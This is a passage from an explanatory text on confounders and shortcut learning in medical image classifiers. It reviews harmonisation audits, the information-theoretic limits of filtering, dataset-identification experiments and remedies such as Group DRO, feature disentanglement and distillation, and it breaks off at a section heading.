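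Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues (2026) showed in *Frozen site-probe accuracy is not a standalone harmonization score* that this happens with real harmonisation methods. They took one brain-scan slice from each of 1,112 people across the 17 sites of ABIDE I, the autism collection in which Rahbar found that even untrained networks' features reveal the site. They harmonised the slices with seven methods, most of which aimed to make every scan look like one from the largest site, New York University (NYU). The tests used 90 people from the other 16 sites, so guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.06.

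| Images | Frozen probe | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | – |
| Histogram matching | 0.44 | 0.87–0.91 |
| CycleGAN (image translation) | 0.31 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Diffusion model (image translation) | 0.35–0.37 | 0.87–0.91 |
| HACA3 (separates anatomy from contrast) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Plain blur | 0.07 | not tested |

The range 0.87–0.91 covers the first three methods together. The somewhat different training procedures for the frozen and retrained probes do not explain the gap. Probes trained on the original slices with the same procedure as the retrained ones scored only 0.33 to 0.45 on the first three methods and 0.25 to 0.29 on HACA3.

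The blur would rank as the best harmonisation method if the frozen probe were the only test. It reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, even though it made the scans' intensities less like NYU's, because the probe assigned almost every blurred image to a single site, Yale. The probe often classified the CycleGAN and HACA3 outputs as NYU, as it would if harmonisation had worked, but the retrained probes could still recover the original sites.

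The frozen probe's score also depended heavily on the random starting point of its training. Islam and colleagues trained it from five such points, and the scores on the same CycleGAN images ranged from 0.13 to 0.59. High accuracy on the original scans did not guarantee a high score on the CycleGAN images, since one probe scored 0.98 on the former and 0.20 on the latter. Probes trained four times as long varied less, scoring from 0.44 to 0.54.

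### What the retrained probes were detecting

The outline of the head alone identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86. Age, sex and diagnosis together gave only 0.22, so recorded differences between the patients explain little of this. Adjusting intensities cannot remove differences in head shape or in how a site frames the head, and a retrained probe could score well from those differences alone.

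Islam and colleagues therefore trained other probes on intensity histograms, which contain no shapes. On HACA3's outputs, these scored 0.71, close to the 0.75 from the full images. HACA3 had changed the intensities enough that the frozen probe failed, but they still differed from site to site. Only histogram matching prevented the histogram probes from identifying the site, and only on whole heads, where it equalises the histograms by design. Image probes could still identify the site after histogram matching, as the example of the fine and coarse stripes suggests.

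When the tests were repeated with the skull and scalp removed, the retrained probes still did much better than probes trained on original scans for most methods. For HACA3, the retrained image probes did no better than the outline of the brain, but a retrained histogram probe still scored 0.48, compared with 0.10 for one trained on the original scans.

The audit is too small to rank the methods. It used a single collection, with two to 15 test subjects per site, and the researchers built their own untuned versions of every method except HACA3. One clear counterexample is enough, though, to show that a low frozen score does not prove that the site information is gone, and HACA3 provides one. The result held when the researchers repeated the test across 928 people, with probes trained on the original scans scoring 0.25 and retrained probes scoring 0.77.

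Anyone who harmonises a dataset should therefore check it with a retrained probe. A developer will train the diagnostic classifier on the harmonised images, so it can learn whatever a retrained probe can learn, and an old probe's performance on these unfamiliar images is irrelevant. Islam and colleagues recommend training several probes, adding separate ones for head shape and intensity, and also measuring the distance to the target site. Even if retrained probes score low, this only means that those particular probes failed, as a single cut-off does on the 0-or-2 example.

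### The case for harmonising

Yang and colleagues describe the aim of these methods as making comparisons between people and groups more reliable, rather than eliminating every systematic difference, and developers do not usually promise to make sites indistinguishable. Pooling scans from many hospitals gives researchers enough patients to study rare diseases and subtle effects, but differences between scanners can hide those effects or create false ones. Removing shifts in average and spread may be enough for a planned analysis of a few measurements.

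Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-informed image harmonization results in improved scanner effect removal and prediction*, tested harmonisation on 2,108 scans of 818 people from 58 sites in an Alzheimer's study. They measured cortical thickness at thousands of points in the brain. Before harmonisation, average thickness differed significantly between scanners at 92% of the points, and its variance at 52%. After either ComBat or their own version, which also takes account of neighbouring points, these figures were below 0.5% and 4%. Both methods equalise the average and variance, so the test would not detect any other difference between scanners.

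Their best version also improved predictions of age, sex, Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and a genetic risk factor. But the researchers had given the harmonisation model all five of these characteristics. Rearranging the ComBat formula shows why that matters:

harmonised *y* = (*y* − *γ*ₛ) / *δ*ₛ + (1 − 1/*δ*ₛ)(*α* + *xβ*)

Unless *δ*ₛ is exactly 1, the patient's diagnosis, which is part of *x*, changes the harmonised measurement. Suppose Alzheimer's disease lowers the expected thickness by 0.3 mm and a site has a *δ*ₛ of 2. If two people at that site have identical measurements but only one has an Alzheimer's diagnosis, their harmonised measurements will differ by 0.15 mm. A classifier could learn to use that difference to predict the diagnosis. Reinhardt and colleagues harmonised the scans before dividing them for cross-validation, so some of the improvement may have come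 from this leak. The gains were smaller for cognitive test scores, which they had left out of the model.

A clinic could not harmonise a new patient's scan in this way, because it does not yet know the diagnosis. ComBat also needs enough scans from each scanner to estimate that scanner's effects, so a clinic cannot apply it directly to the first patient from a new hospital.

### Erasing the disease

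Leaving the diagnosis out avoids the leak but can remove signs of the disease. In the invented two-hospital dataset, 90% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B have the disease. Suppose the disease raises a measurement from 0 to 10 and the two scanners are identical. The average is then 9 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B. A method given only the hospital labels treats this gap as a scanner effect, so it lowers every measurement from A by 4 and raises every measurement from B by 4.

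| Group | Patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, hospital A | 450 | 10 | 6 |
| Diseased, hospital B | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 50 | 0 | −4 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 450 | 0 | 4 |

Harmonisation shrinks the average difference between diseased and healthy patients from 10 to 3.6, even though there was no scanner effect to correct.

If ComBat is given each patient's diagnosis, it can avoid this mistake, because each hospital has both diseased and healthy patients and the difference between the two groups is 10 in each hospital. If all the diseased patients came from A and all the healthy ones from B, no calculation on these data could separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner. Yang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit on every harmonisation method, which gets worse as the overlap between sites shrinks.

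Image-translation networks such as CycleGAN learn to make a scan look typical of the target site, but Yang and colleagues warn that they can add or suppress subtle biological details in ways that are hard to detect. In pathology, Howard and colleagues found that greyscale conversion was best at hiding which hospital an image came from, but thought it probably also discarded useful biological information. They advise against equalising texture, although it differs greatly between hospitals, because it is closely tied to tumour biology.

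The most direct way to check harmonisation is to scan the same people at several sites, since any difference between one person's scans should then be technical. Such datasets are small. ON-Harmony, one of the largest that Yang and colleagues list, has 20 volunteers scanned on six machines. All were healthy, so the dataset can show whether harmonisation preserves ordinary anatomy but not whether it preserves signs of disease.

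## Why pre-processing cannot filter out every confounder

Cropping, masking and normalising can each leave signs of the hospital in an image, as can other filters, because a filter removes only what its designer specified. A hospital usually affects many properties of its images, so a classifier can use whichever ones remain. A filter that removed every sign of the hospital could also remove much of the evidence of disease.

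### What processing does to information

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that an image X provides about some fact Y, such as the hospital or the diagnosis. For any processing step *t*,

I(*t*(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Under the data processing inequality, processing can't create information, though it can reduce noise or make a calculation feasible (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017).

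The inequality applies to information about both the hospital and the disease. Blurring every image adds no information about the hospital, but it may destroy the signs of disease before the signs of the hospital. A developer who doesn't know which features of the images reveal the hospital can be sure of removing those features only by removing everything, for example by turning every image black.

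Filtering an image can make a remaining shortcut easier to learn, because processing can make information easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, someone could extract as much information from it as from the decrypted text, but any real reader does far better with the decrypted text. Sourget and colleagues' masks may have made a shortcut easier to learn by making the size of the optic disc obvious.

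In principle, a filter could remove all information about which hospital an image came from and very little else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much information can survive when a function removes every trace of a concept, such as gender, from a network's features. The limit is H(X|A), the information in the features X that the concept A does not already provide. If the features hold 10 bits and one of them identifies the hospital, the function can keep at most 9, because keeping 9.5 would reveal at least 0.5 bits about the hospital.

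An X-ray holds far more than 10 bits, and one bit is enough to distinguish two hospitals, so this limit alone would permit an almost intact image. But the right function is hard to find, because the paper derives its functions from the distribution of the data for each value of the concept, and nobody has a complete description of how X-rays from two hospitals differ. Developers therefore use simpler filters that target particular properties.

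### Traces that nobody thought to remove

Some differences between images are too subtle for a designer to notice. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of image processing in the features of 47 pretrained networks. They processed photographs with different settings and trained linear probes to predict the settings from the features. For networks trained to match pictures with text, the probes could exceed 80% accuracy in predicting the amount of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing. Guessing would give 17% for compression, which had six levels, and 33% for sharpening and resizing.

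The researchers also tried to predict the camera's manufacturer after covering the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for the networks to recognise objects. No photographer's work appeared in both the training and test sets. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time, but the probes were right more than 20% of the time for every network trained on pictures and text, and more than 30% for some. These scores are modest, but they come from a thin border that most people would expect to contain nothing useful.

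Equalising brightness or cropping to the centre does not target any of these traces. Even a statistic the designer did consider may miss a difference between hospitals, as with the two invented hospitals whose measurements had the same average and variance but no values in common.

### One source, many cues

Removing some of the cues may make little difference if the remaining ones are accurate enough. Suppose five independent cues each identify the hospital correctly 80% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 94% of the time. That falls to 90% if a filter removes two cues and to 80% if it removes four.

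Experiments on large photograph collections show how many such cues there can be. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced the game "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier has to identify which collection a picture came from. Liu and He revived it in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), using three collections that seemed much more diverse: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, from the wider web. After training on a million images from each collection, a network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the training images for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

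The network was doing more than memorising its training images. When Liu and He randomly divided YFCC into three artificial collections, networks could memorise small training sets but did no better than guessing on new images.

Liu and He also trained new networks on altered versions of all the images. Accuracy was 80–81% after random colour changes, 75–77% with added noise and 78–81% after blurring. It was still 68.4% when the images were reduced to 32×32 pixels. They took these results as evidence that the networks were using more than subtle technical traces.

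Zeng, Yin and Liu tried to find out what the networks were using instead in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024). They reduced the images to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each version. Their reference accuracy on full images was 82.0%, slightly lower than Liu and He's because they trained for less time.

| What remained of the image | Accuracy | Points below reference |
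|---|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% | – |
| High frequencies (fine detail) | 79.2% | 2.8 |
| A copy compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% | 4.6 |
| Object outlines | 73.2% | 8.8 |
| Depth (estimated distance of each point) | 73.1% | 8.9 |
| Edges | 71.0% | 11.0 |
| Low frequencies (coarse structure) | 70.4% | 11.6 |
| A map of object types | 69.8% | 12.2 |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% | 15.9 |
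| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% | 20.1 |
| All the pixels, in random order | 52.2% | 29.8 |
| Average colour | 48.5% | 33.5 |

Accuracy in every row is well above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The two frequency filters give the clearest evidence of redundancy. Both were applied to greyscale images and divided the frequencies at the same point, so each kept what the other discarded. Either half was enough to identify the collection most of the time, much as networks could recognise race in chest X-rays after either kind of filtering.

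Many of these cues overlap. When Zeng and colleagues gave a network both the shuffled pixels and the object outlines, its accuracy was 74.2%, barely higher than with the outlines alone. With shuffled pixels and labelled boxes, accuracy was 68.9%, about seven points higher than with the boxes alone. Removing the colour differences would therefore have achieved very little while the outlines remained.

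### Different content or different resolution?

High accuracy in this game doesn't necessarily mean that the collections show different things. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that earlier researchers overlooked resolution. Images in the three collections tend to have different original sizes, so shrinking them all to 224×224 pixels leaves different traces.

They tested this by giving trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures that contained no objects or scenes. When the textures were 100×100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, three networks classified 746 to 831 of them as DataComp images. When the textures were 640×640, a size more common in CC, the networks classified 493 to 571 as CC images. Size alone could therefore influence the networks' answers, though much more strongly for DataComp than for CC.

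Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to disrupt the traces by shrinking every image to 112×112 pixels and enlarging it again. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Some of this drop may have come from losing fine detail in the objects. Liu and He's network still reached 78.4% on images reduced to 64×64 pixels, but it was trained on 100 times as many images.

In another experiment, the researchers shrank each image, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted this coarser copy from the original. Networks trained only on the differences reached 88–89%, higher than networks trained on the ordinary images. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the researchers calculated the differences from the full-size images, whereas the networks trained on ordinary images received only small versions. The subtraction also doesn't isolate the traces of resizing, because it leaves edges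 and fine texture, which also depend on what the picture shows.

To measure differences in content more directly, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the photographs into three clusters by similarity, using features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. The grouping did not use the names of the collections. Even when they matched clusters to collections in the way that gave the highest accuracy, only 47% of the photographs were in the right cluster. The same method was 82% accurate on a standard set of ten object types. They concluded that supervised classifiers greatly overstate the differences in content.

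They are right that the 84.7% figure does not measure those differences, but the clusters may understate them. Clustering picks out the largest divisions among the photographs, perhaps between people and landscapes, and can miss a smaller difference that consistently separates the collections. In Zeng and colleagues' test, the collection could be identified from written descriptions alone 66.1% of the time. Image quality may have affected the software that wrote the descriptions, but differences in content are the simpler explanation.

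Image resolution remained detectable even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions and trained with random colour changes and blurring. Clustering can't show whether a filter has removed a confounder. In one test, it separated original images from artificially sharpened copies no better than guessing, while a network trained using labels to tell them apart was right 95.4% of the time. A diagnostic classifier also learns from labels, so it could use such a difference if it correlated with the disease.

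### The same game with chest X-rays

Chest X-rays look much more alike than web photographs, and researchers can standardise them more thoroughly. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four collections: NIH, Stanford, Boston and PadChest. They saved all the images with the same JPEG compression, resized them, and rescaled each one to the same average and variance. They then cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners, where technicians' markers usually appear.

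A ResNet-50 network trained on these images identified the collection with an average F1 score of 99.3 out of 100. The score hardly changed when the researchers enlarged the black patches in the corners, so the network didn't need the parts of the image that the enlargement covered. The researchers then trained new networks on reduced versions of the images.

| What remained of the X-ray | Average F1 |
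|---|---|
| Lungs and heart only | 99.0 |
| Cropped image, cut into tiles and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Cropped image, shrunk to 32×32 pixels | 93.7 |
| Outlines of organs and other structures | 88.6 |
| Filled shapes of the same structures | 86.6 |
| Cropped image, all pixels shuffled | 62.5 |

Guessing among four collections of equal size would score about 25. Randomly varying the intensity and texture of the training images lowered the score for the cropped X-rays, but only to 98.3.

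Dack and Dai conclude that intensity and texture are the main cues and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. Their results support the view that texture matters, but a score of 88.6 from outlines alone is hard to reconcile with the claim about structure. The left lung, for example, filled 16.8% of the image on average in PadChest and 12.2% in the Stanford collection. This could reflect differences in the patients, in how staff framed the chest, or in how well the segmentation software worked on each collection. A filter for intensity would not remove any of these differences.

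Where the source is correlated with a disease, standardising the files and hiding the markers would therefore leave plenty of information for a shortcut.

### The cost of removing every trace

Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of images, and 80% of the patients at A and 20% of those at B have the disease. If a filter removes every trace of the hospital, the filtered images have the same distribution at both. Any classifier that uses them must therefore label the same share of patients "diseased" at A as at B.

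If that share is half, the classifier labels 50 out of every 100 patients at A as diseased. Since 80 of those 100 are ill, it must miss at least 30. At B it also labels 50 out of 100 as diseased, but only 20 are ill, so it must label at least 30 healthy patients as diseased. It therefore makes at least 60 errors among 200 patients, so its accuracy is at most 70%.

Choosing a different share does not help. If the classifier labels the same share *q* of images as diseased at both hospitals, its error rate is at least |0.8 − *q*| at A and |*q* − 0.2| at B. These add up to at least 0.6 whatever *q* is, so the average error rate is at least 0.3 and the average accuracy is at most 70%. A classifier that used only the hospital would be 80% accurate.

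Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general rule. They were studying fairness between groups of people, but the mathematics is the same for hospitals:

error rate at A + error rate at B ≥ |disease rate at A − disease rate at B|

The rule holds for every filter and classifier. For the earlier invented dataset, where 90% of patients at one hospital and 10% at the other had the disease, the ceiling is only 60%.

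Even to reach the ceiling of 70% accuracy while making the hospitals indistinguishable, a filter would have to corrupt the evidence of disease. If it kept a perfect sign of the disease and removed everything else, the images would still reveal something about the hospital, because the sign would appear in 80% of A's images and 20% of B's. The filter could reach the ceiling by hiding the disease in the images of 30 of every 80 ill patients at A and adding false signs of it to the images of 30 of every 80 healthy patients at B.

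The lower limit on the combined error is smaller when the filter removes only part of the hospital signal. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) restates a version of the rule in which this limit falls by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two hospitals in the probability of any event that depends on the filtered images. With equal numbers of images from each hospital, this distance determines the accuracy of the best possible probe, which gives the following limits for the 80/20 example.

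| Best possible probe's accuracy for the hospital | Highest possible accuracy for the disease |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 70% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 100% |

Filtering the images until no possible probe could beat guessing would make it impossible to diagnose these patients accurately. A real probe's score of 50% does not prove that the 70% ceiling applies, because the probe may miss information that the best possible one would detect.

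The ceiling on accuracy exists because disease rates differ between the two hospitals. If the same share of patients were ill at both, a classifier could in principle be perfect even if the images contained no information about the hospital.

### Independence within each label

A better requirement is to make the hospitals indistinguishable among diseased patients, and separately among healthy ones. In the 80/20 example, a perfect classifier meets this requirement because it labels every diseased patient "diseased" and every healthy patient "healthy" at both hospitals. Its overall output still differs between the hospitals, but only because their disease rates differ.

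Zhao and colleagues prove that the lower limit on the combined error then falls to zero. This makes an accurate classifier possible but does not guarantee one, because the features must still contain enough information to predict the disease. A black image meets the requirement but contains no such information.

Enforcing this kind of independence requires diagnosis labels. Suppose a bright patch appears in 80% of hospital A's images and 20% of hospital B's. It might be the disease, which the filter should keep, or a cable that A's staff leave in the picture more often, which the filter should remove. The images and hospital names are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone could determine whether to remove the patch.

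Zhao and colleagues use the labels during training. One network learns features that predict the label, while two others, called adversaries, are trained to predict the group from those features. One adversary is trained only on examples with a positive label and the other only on examples with a negative label. Training penalises the first network for features that help either adversary. After training, the first network can process a new input without its label or group.

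On balanced data, this method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the existing methods tested. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method that equalised the error rates between groups, but it lost accuracy in doing so. It also requires examples of both labels from both groups.

The requirement can also be too strict. If A treats more advanced cases, its diseased patients really look different from B's, and making them indistinguishable could remove signs of severity. Comparing patients at the same stage would avoid this, but it would require even more detailed labels that record severity.

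### When pre-processing is enough

Pre-processing can remove a confounder if the developer has identified it, if it is confined to one place in the image or one measurable statistic, and if it does not overlap with signs of the condition. The vitamin E capsule in the left–right brain scans met all three requirements. It lay outside the skull, and removing the scalp did not change the brain's orientation.

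A technical setting, such as the level of JPEG compression, can also be a confounder. Ramos and colleagues' experiments include a baseline in which every training and test image receives the same processing, so that the processing cannot make some images look more alike than others. But images that were already compressed at different levels may still keep traces of those differences, because the new compression is applied on top of the old. It is safer to start from the original files and process them all once in the same way.

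Brain shape fails the last condition when the task is to detect Alzheimer's disease, because the disease itself shrinks the brain. Resolution in the web photographs fails the condition about place, because resizing affects the whole image.

A probe retrained on the filtered images, with diseased and healthy patients kept separate, can test whether the filter removed its target, but only if the probe is trained to predict that target. Dack and Dai's black patches may have hidden the corner markers completely, but a probe trained to predict which collection an image came from would still have scored almost 100%.

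## Changing the data or the training, and testing at a new site

When a confounder affects the whole image, developers can change which images the classifier trains on, or how training responds to the classifier's errors, without editing the images themselves. These remedies are meant to stop the classifier from relying on the confounder, though with some of them the classifier still encodes it. They differ mainly in what developers must know or have beforehand.

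| Remedy | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more images | the mix of training images | knowing the confounder, and access to the missing patients |
| Reweighting or oversampling | how much each image counts | a record of the confounder for every training image |
| Worst-group training | which errors matter most | the same record, for the validation images too |
| Retraining the last layer | the final weights only | a balanced set of images, preferably new to the network |
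| Separating features | the internal features | a record of the confounder for the training images |
| Counterfactual examples | adds edited images | an image generator, and someone who can label its output |
| Distillation from a clean teacher | the internal features | a small set of images without the shortcut |

### Giving rare groups more weight

The most direct remedy is to collect images that break the correlation. The invented two-hospital dataset has 450 images in each common group and 50 in each rare one. Adding 400 images of healthy patients from hospital A and 400 of diseased patients from hospital B would make hospital and disease independent. If a group has no images, collecting some is the only one of the first four remedies that can help, because the other three need images from that group.

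Reweighting and oversampling (showing rare images more often) take less effort but add no new patients, and a large network can memorise the 100 rare images.

Worst-group training changes the goal. Instead of lowering the average loss, it looks for the weights *w* that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

min over *w* of [ max over *g* of L_g(*w*) ]

L_g(*w*) = (1/*n*_g) × the sum of the losses on the images in group *g*

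A group *g* is a combination of label and confounder, and *n*_g is its number of training images. Suppose one classifier uses only the hospital and gives its answer 90% probability. Another uses only the sign of disease, which predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in every group, and gives its answer 85% probability.

| Classifier uses | Loss in common groups | Loss in rare groups | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
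|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| Sign of disease | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Ordinary training prefers the hospital and worst-group training prefers the sign.

The standard method is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). Delzer and Bender explain that the improved version trains on all the groups at every step but gives more weight to those whose losses have been high. Because small groups usually generalise worse, it can also add *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of images in the group and *C* is a constant the developer chooses. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.05 for a group of 450 images and 0.14 for a group of 50.

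Memorising can make this method fail too. Once a network has memorised the rare images, their training loss is close to zero, so minimising the worst-group loss brings no further improvement. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with early stopping and a strong penalty on large weights.

Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives the confounder too much weight in its last layer. Developers therefore freeze the other layers and retrain only the last one on equal numbers of images from every group. This is fast, but the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. For the two hospitals, that set could have at most 200 images, and keeping them out of the original training would leave it with no rare images.

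### Separating the confounder's features

Feature disentanglement splits a network's internal features into two parts, *z*₁ for the task and *z*₂ for the confounder. Training rewards each part for predicting its own target and penalises any statistical dependence *D* between them:

loss = ½(L_task + L_confounder) + *λD*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training has the same aim but uses a single set of features and reverses the confounder's gradient, as Brown and colleagues did with age.

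Müller and Berens benchmarked these methods on three tasks, each with one known confounder. In the first, networks sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, and the confounder was whether the strokes were thin or thick. In the second, they detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the Stanford collection, with the patient's sex as the confounder. In the third, they detected drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, and the researchers created the confounder by filtering out a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The confounder matched the label in 95% of the training images but in only 5% of the images in the hardest test.

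The first three columns of figures give the AUC on that reversed test. The last gives the accuracy of a simple classifier at predicting the patient's sex from the X-ray features meant for the diagnosis. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Digits | Fluid | Drusen | Sex read from task features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing (oversampling) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
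| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC by only 0.01, much less than the variation between the five training runs. The combination had a clearer advantage on the eye scans, where its results also varied less. Penalising mutual information worked about as well, but training took 52 minutes on the X-rays and 501 on the digits, compared with three minutes on each for distance correlation with rebalancing.

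Classifiers whose features revealed less about the confounder did not always perform better. On the digits, stroke thickness was 98% readable from the task features after training with maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing, compared with 80% after standard training. Yet the network trained with maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing relied on thickness less, and its AUC on the reversed test was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the standard network.

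Müller and Berens suggest that maximum mean discrepancy separated the features poorly because it is sensitive to how they are distributed. A simpler explanation is that it compares the overall distributions of *z*₁ and *z*₂ rather than measuring their dependence. Two copies of the same features would have a discrepancy of zero despite being completely dependent.

The gains also depended on how strongly the confounder was correlated with the label. On the digits, no method helped much unless the confounder matched the label in more than 85% of training images. At 98%, the best methods raised the AUC by about 0.25 to 0.30. On the X-rays, several methods helped even at 70–85%. A developer with a weakly correlated confounder may therefore gain little from a complicated remedy.

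The standard network in this benchmark also had to predict the confounder, so an ordinary diagnostic classifier might behave differently. Each task targeted only one confounder, but suppressing one shortcut can expose or strengthen another, as happened with the UrbanCars pictures.

### Adding counterfactual examples

Counterfactual examples supply the missing combinations artificially. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. An image generator edits a training picture until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher checks whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class.

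Suppose a hair-colour classifier relies on gender because its training data contain few blond men. When the generator edits a picture of a blond woman until the classifier predicts "not blond", it may produce a man whose hair is still blond. The teacher labels the new picture "blond", and it is added to the training data as an example from the rare group. The classifier is then retrained.

The teacher doesn't need to know the confounder in advance, but must be able to judge the edited images. It can be a human expert or another network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Bender and colleagues also use the teacher to choose between versions of the classifier. They measure how often the teacher agrees that an edit to a validation image really changed its class, and use this rate instead of validation accuracy, which can be misleadingly high when the validation images share the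 training data's confounder.

### Eight training images in a rare group

Delzer and Bender tested CFKD and four other methods with very few examples of the rare groups. They used five sources of images:

- synthetic squares, classified by the brightness of the square, with the background's brightness as the confounder
- celebrity photographs, classified by smile, with the opacity of a watermark as the confounder
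- celebrity photographs, classified by hair colour, with gender as the confounder
- tissue patches from two hospitals, classified by the presence of cancer, with the hospital as the confounder
- rat ovarian follicles, classified by maturity, with size as the confounder.

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, one with two rare groups and one with a single rare group. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, but each rare group had only eight for training and two for validation. The follicle data were less extreme, with at least 93 training images per group.

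Besides CFKD, Group DRO and last-layer retraining, the researchers tested two methods that estimate which direction in the network's features corresponds to the confounder. P-ClArC removes that direction from the features, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. They gave every method except CFKD the true group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
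|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 1.8% | 88.3% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Smiles, two rare groups | 7.3% | 51.2% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
| Hair, two rare groups | 38.2% | 52.1% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Tissue, two rare groups | 9.2% | 45.9% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| Tissue, one rare group | 42.1% | 36.2% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% |
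| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But it lowered worst-group accuracy on the tissue patches with one rare group. Delzer and Bender could not determine why, because judging an edited tissue image requires a pathologist's knowledge.

Last-layer retraining often failed because it used a balanced set of only 32 images, eight from each group, and the network had already been trained on all of them. The network usually classified them perfectly before retraining, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On the follicles, the balanced set had 372 images, and the network initially classified only 81.6% correctly. Retraining then raised the average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

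The tiny validation sets also made it hard to choose settings. When a rare group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a bad setting can look perfect by luck. For P-ClArC on one version of the hair task, correcting the sixth layer worked best on the test images, but correcting the first worked best on the validation images. Methods with many settings were affected most, because trying more settings gives more chances to find one that happens to fit two images.

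The group labels were also hard to obtain. The researchers tried to infer them with SpRAy, which groups images with similar heat maps. It produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, usually after someone had sorted the clusters by hand. Of the 30 images it selected for one rare group in the smile data, only six belonged there.

The comparison favours CFKD in some respects. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender reused training images for last-layer retraining, although the method's inventors recommend new ones. They also applied Group DRO to an already biased network instead of training from scratch. Both researchers helped develop CFKD. They generated four edited images per original, so a hospital using a human teacher would have to check up to 4,000 edited images for a dataset of 1,000.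 Still, the failures with eight training images and two validation images are informative whichever method ranks first.

### Learning from a teacher trained on clean data

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained the teacher on a fifth of the images, all without the shortcut, and the student on the rest, which contained it. Small classifiers attached to the internal layers of both networks let the student match the teacher's predictions at several depths as well as at the final output.

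One task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, with a small square planted as the shortcut. The researchers compared the share of cases a network detected when the square matched the label with the share it detected when the square didn't. When the square matched the label in 95% of the training images, the two shares differed by 91 percentage points for standard training, 98 for Group DRO and 9 for distillation.

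They also trained the networks on X-rays with a square that always matched the label, then tested them on X-rays from another hospital. The AUC was 0.548 for standard training and 0.759 for distillation, slightly above the 0.737 of a network trained entirely on clean images. Distillation that matched only the teacher's final output worked much less well. In a separate task, a teacher trained on only 56 skin photographs, 5% of the original training set, substantially reduced the bias.

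Distillation doesn't require a record of the confounder for every image, but someone has to know that the teacher's images are clean. Boland and colleagues knew this because they had planted the shortcuts themselves. If every available image came from the same few scanners, a developer might have no clean set for training the teacher. The method was also less effective when the shortcut was faint noise across the whole X-ray, which resembles a scanner effect more closely than a square does. With this noise, the gap was still 37 points, compared with 13 for a network trained on clean images.

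### When a correction works at only one hospital

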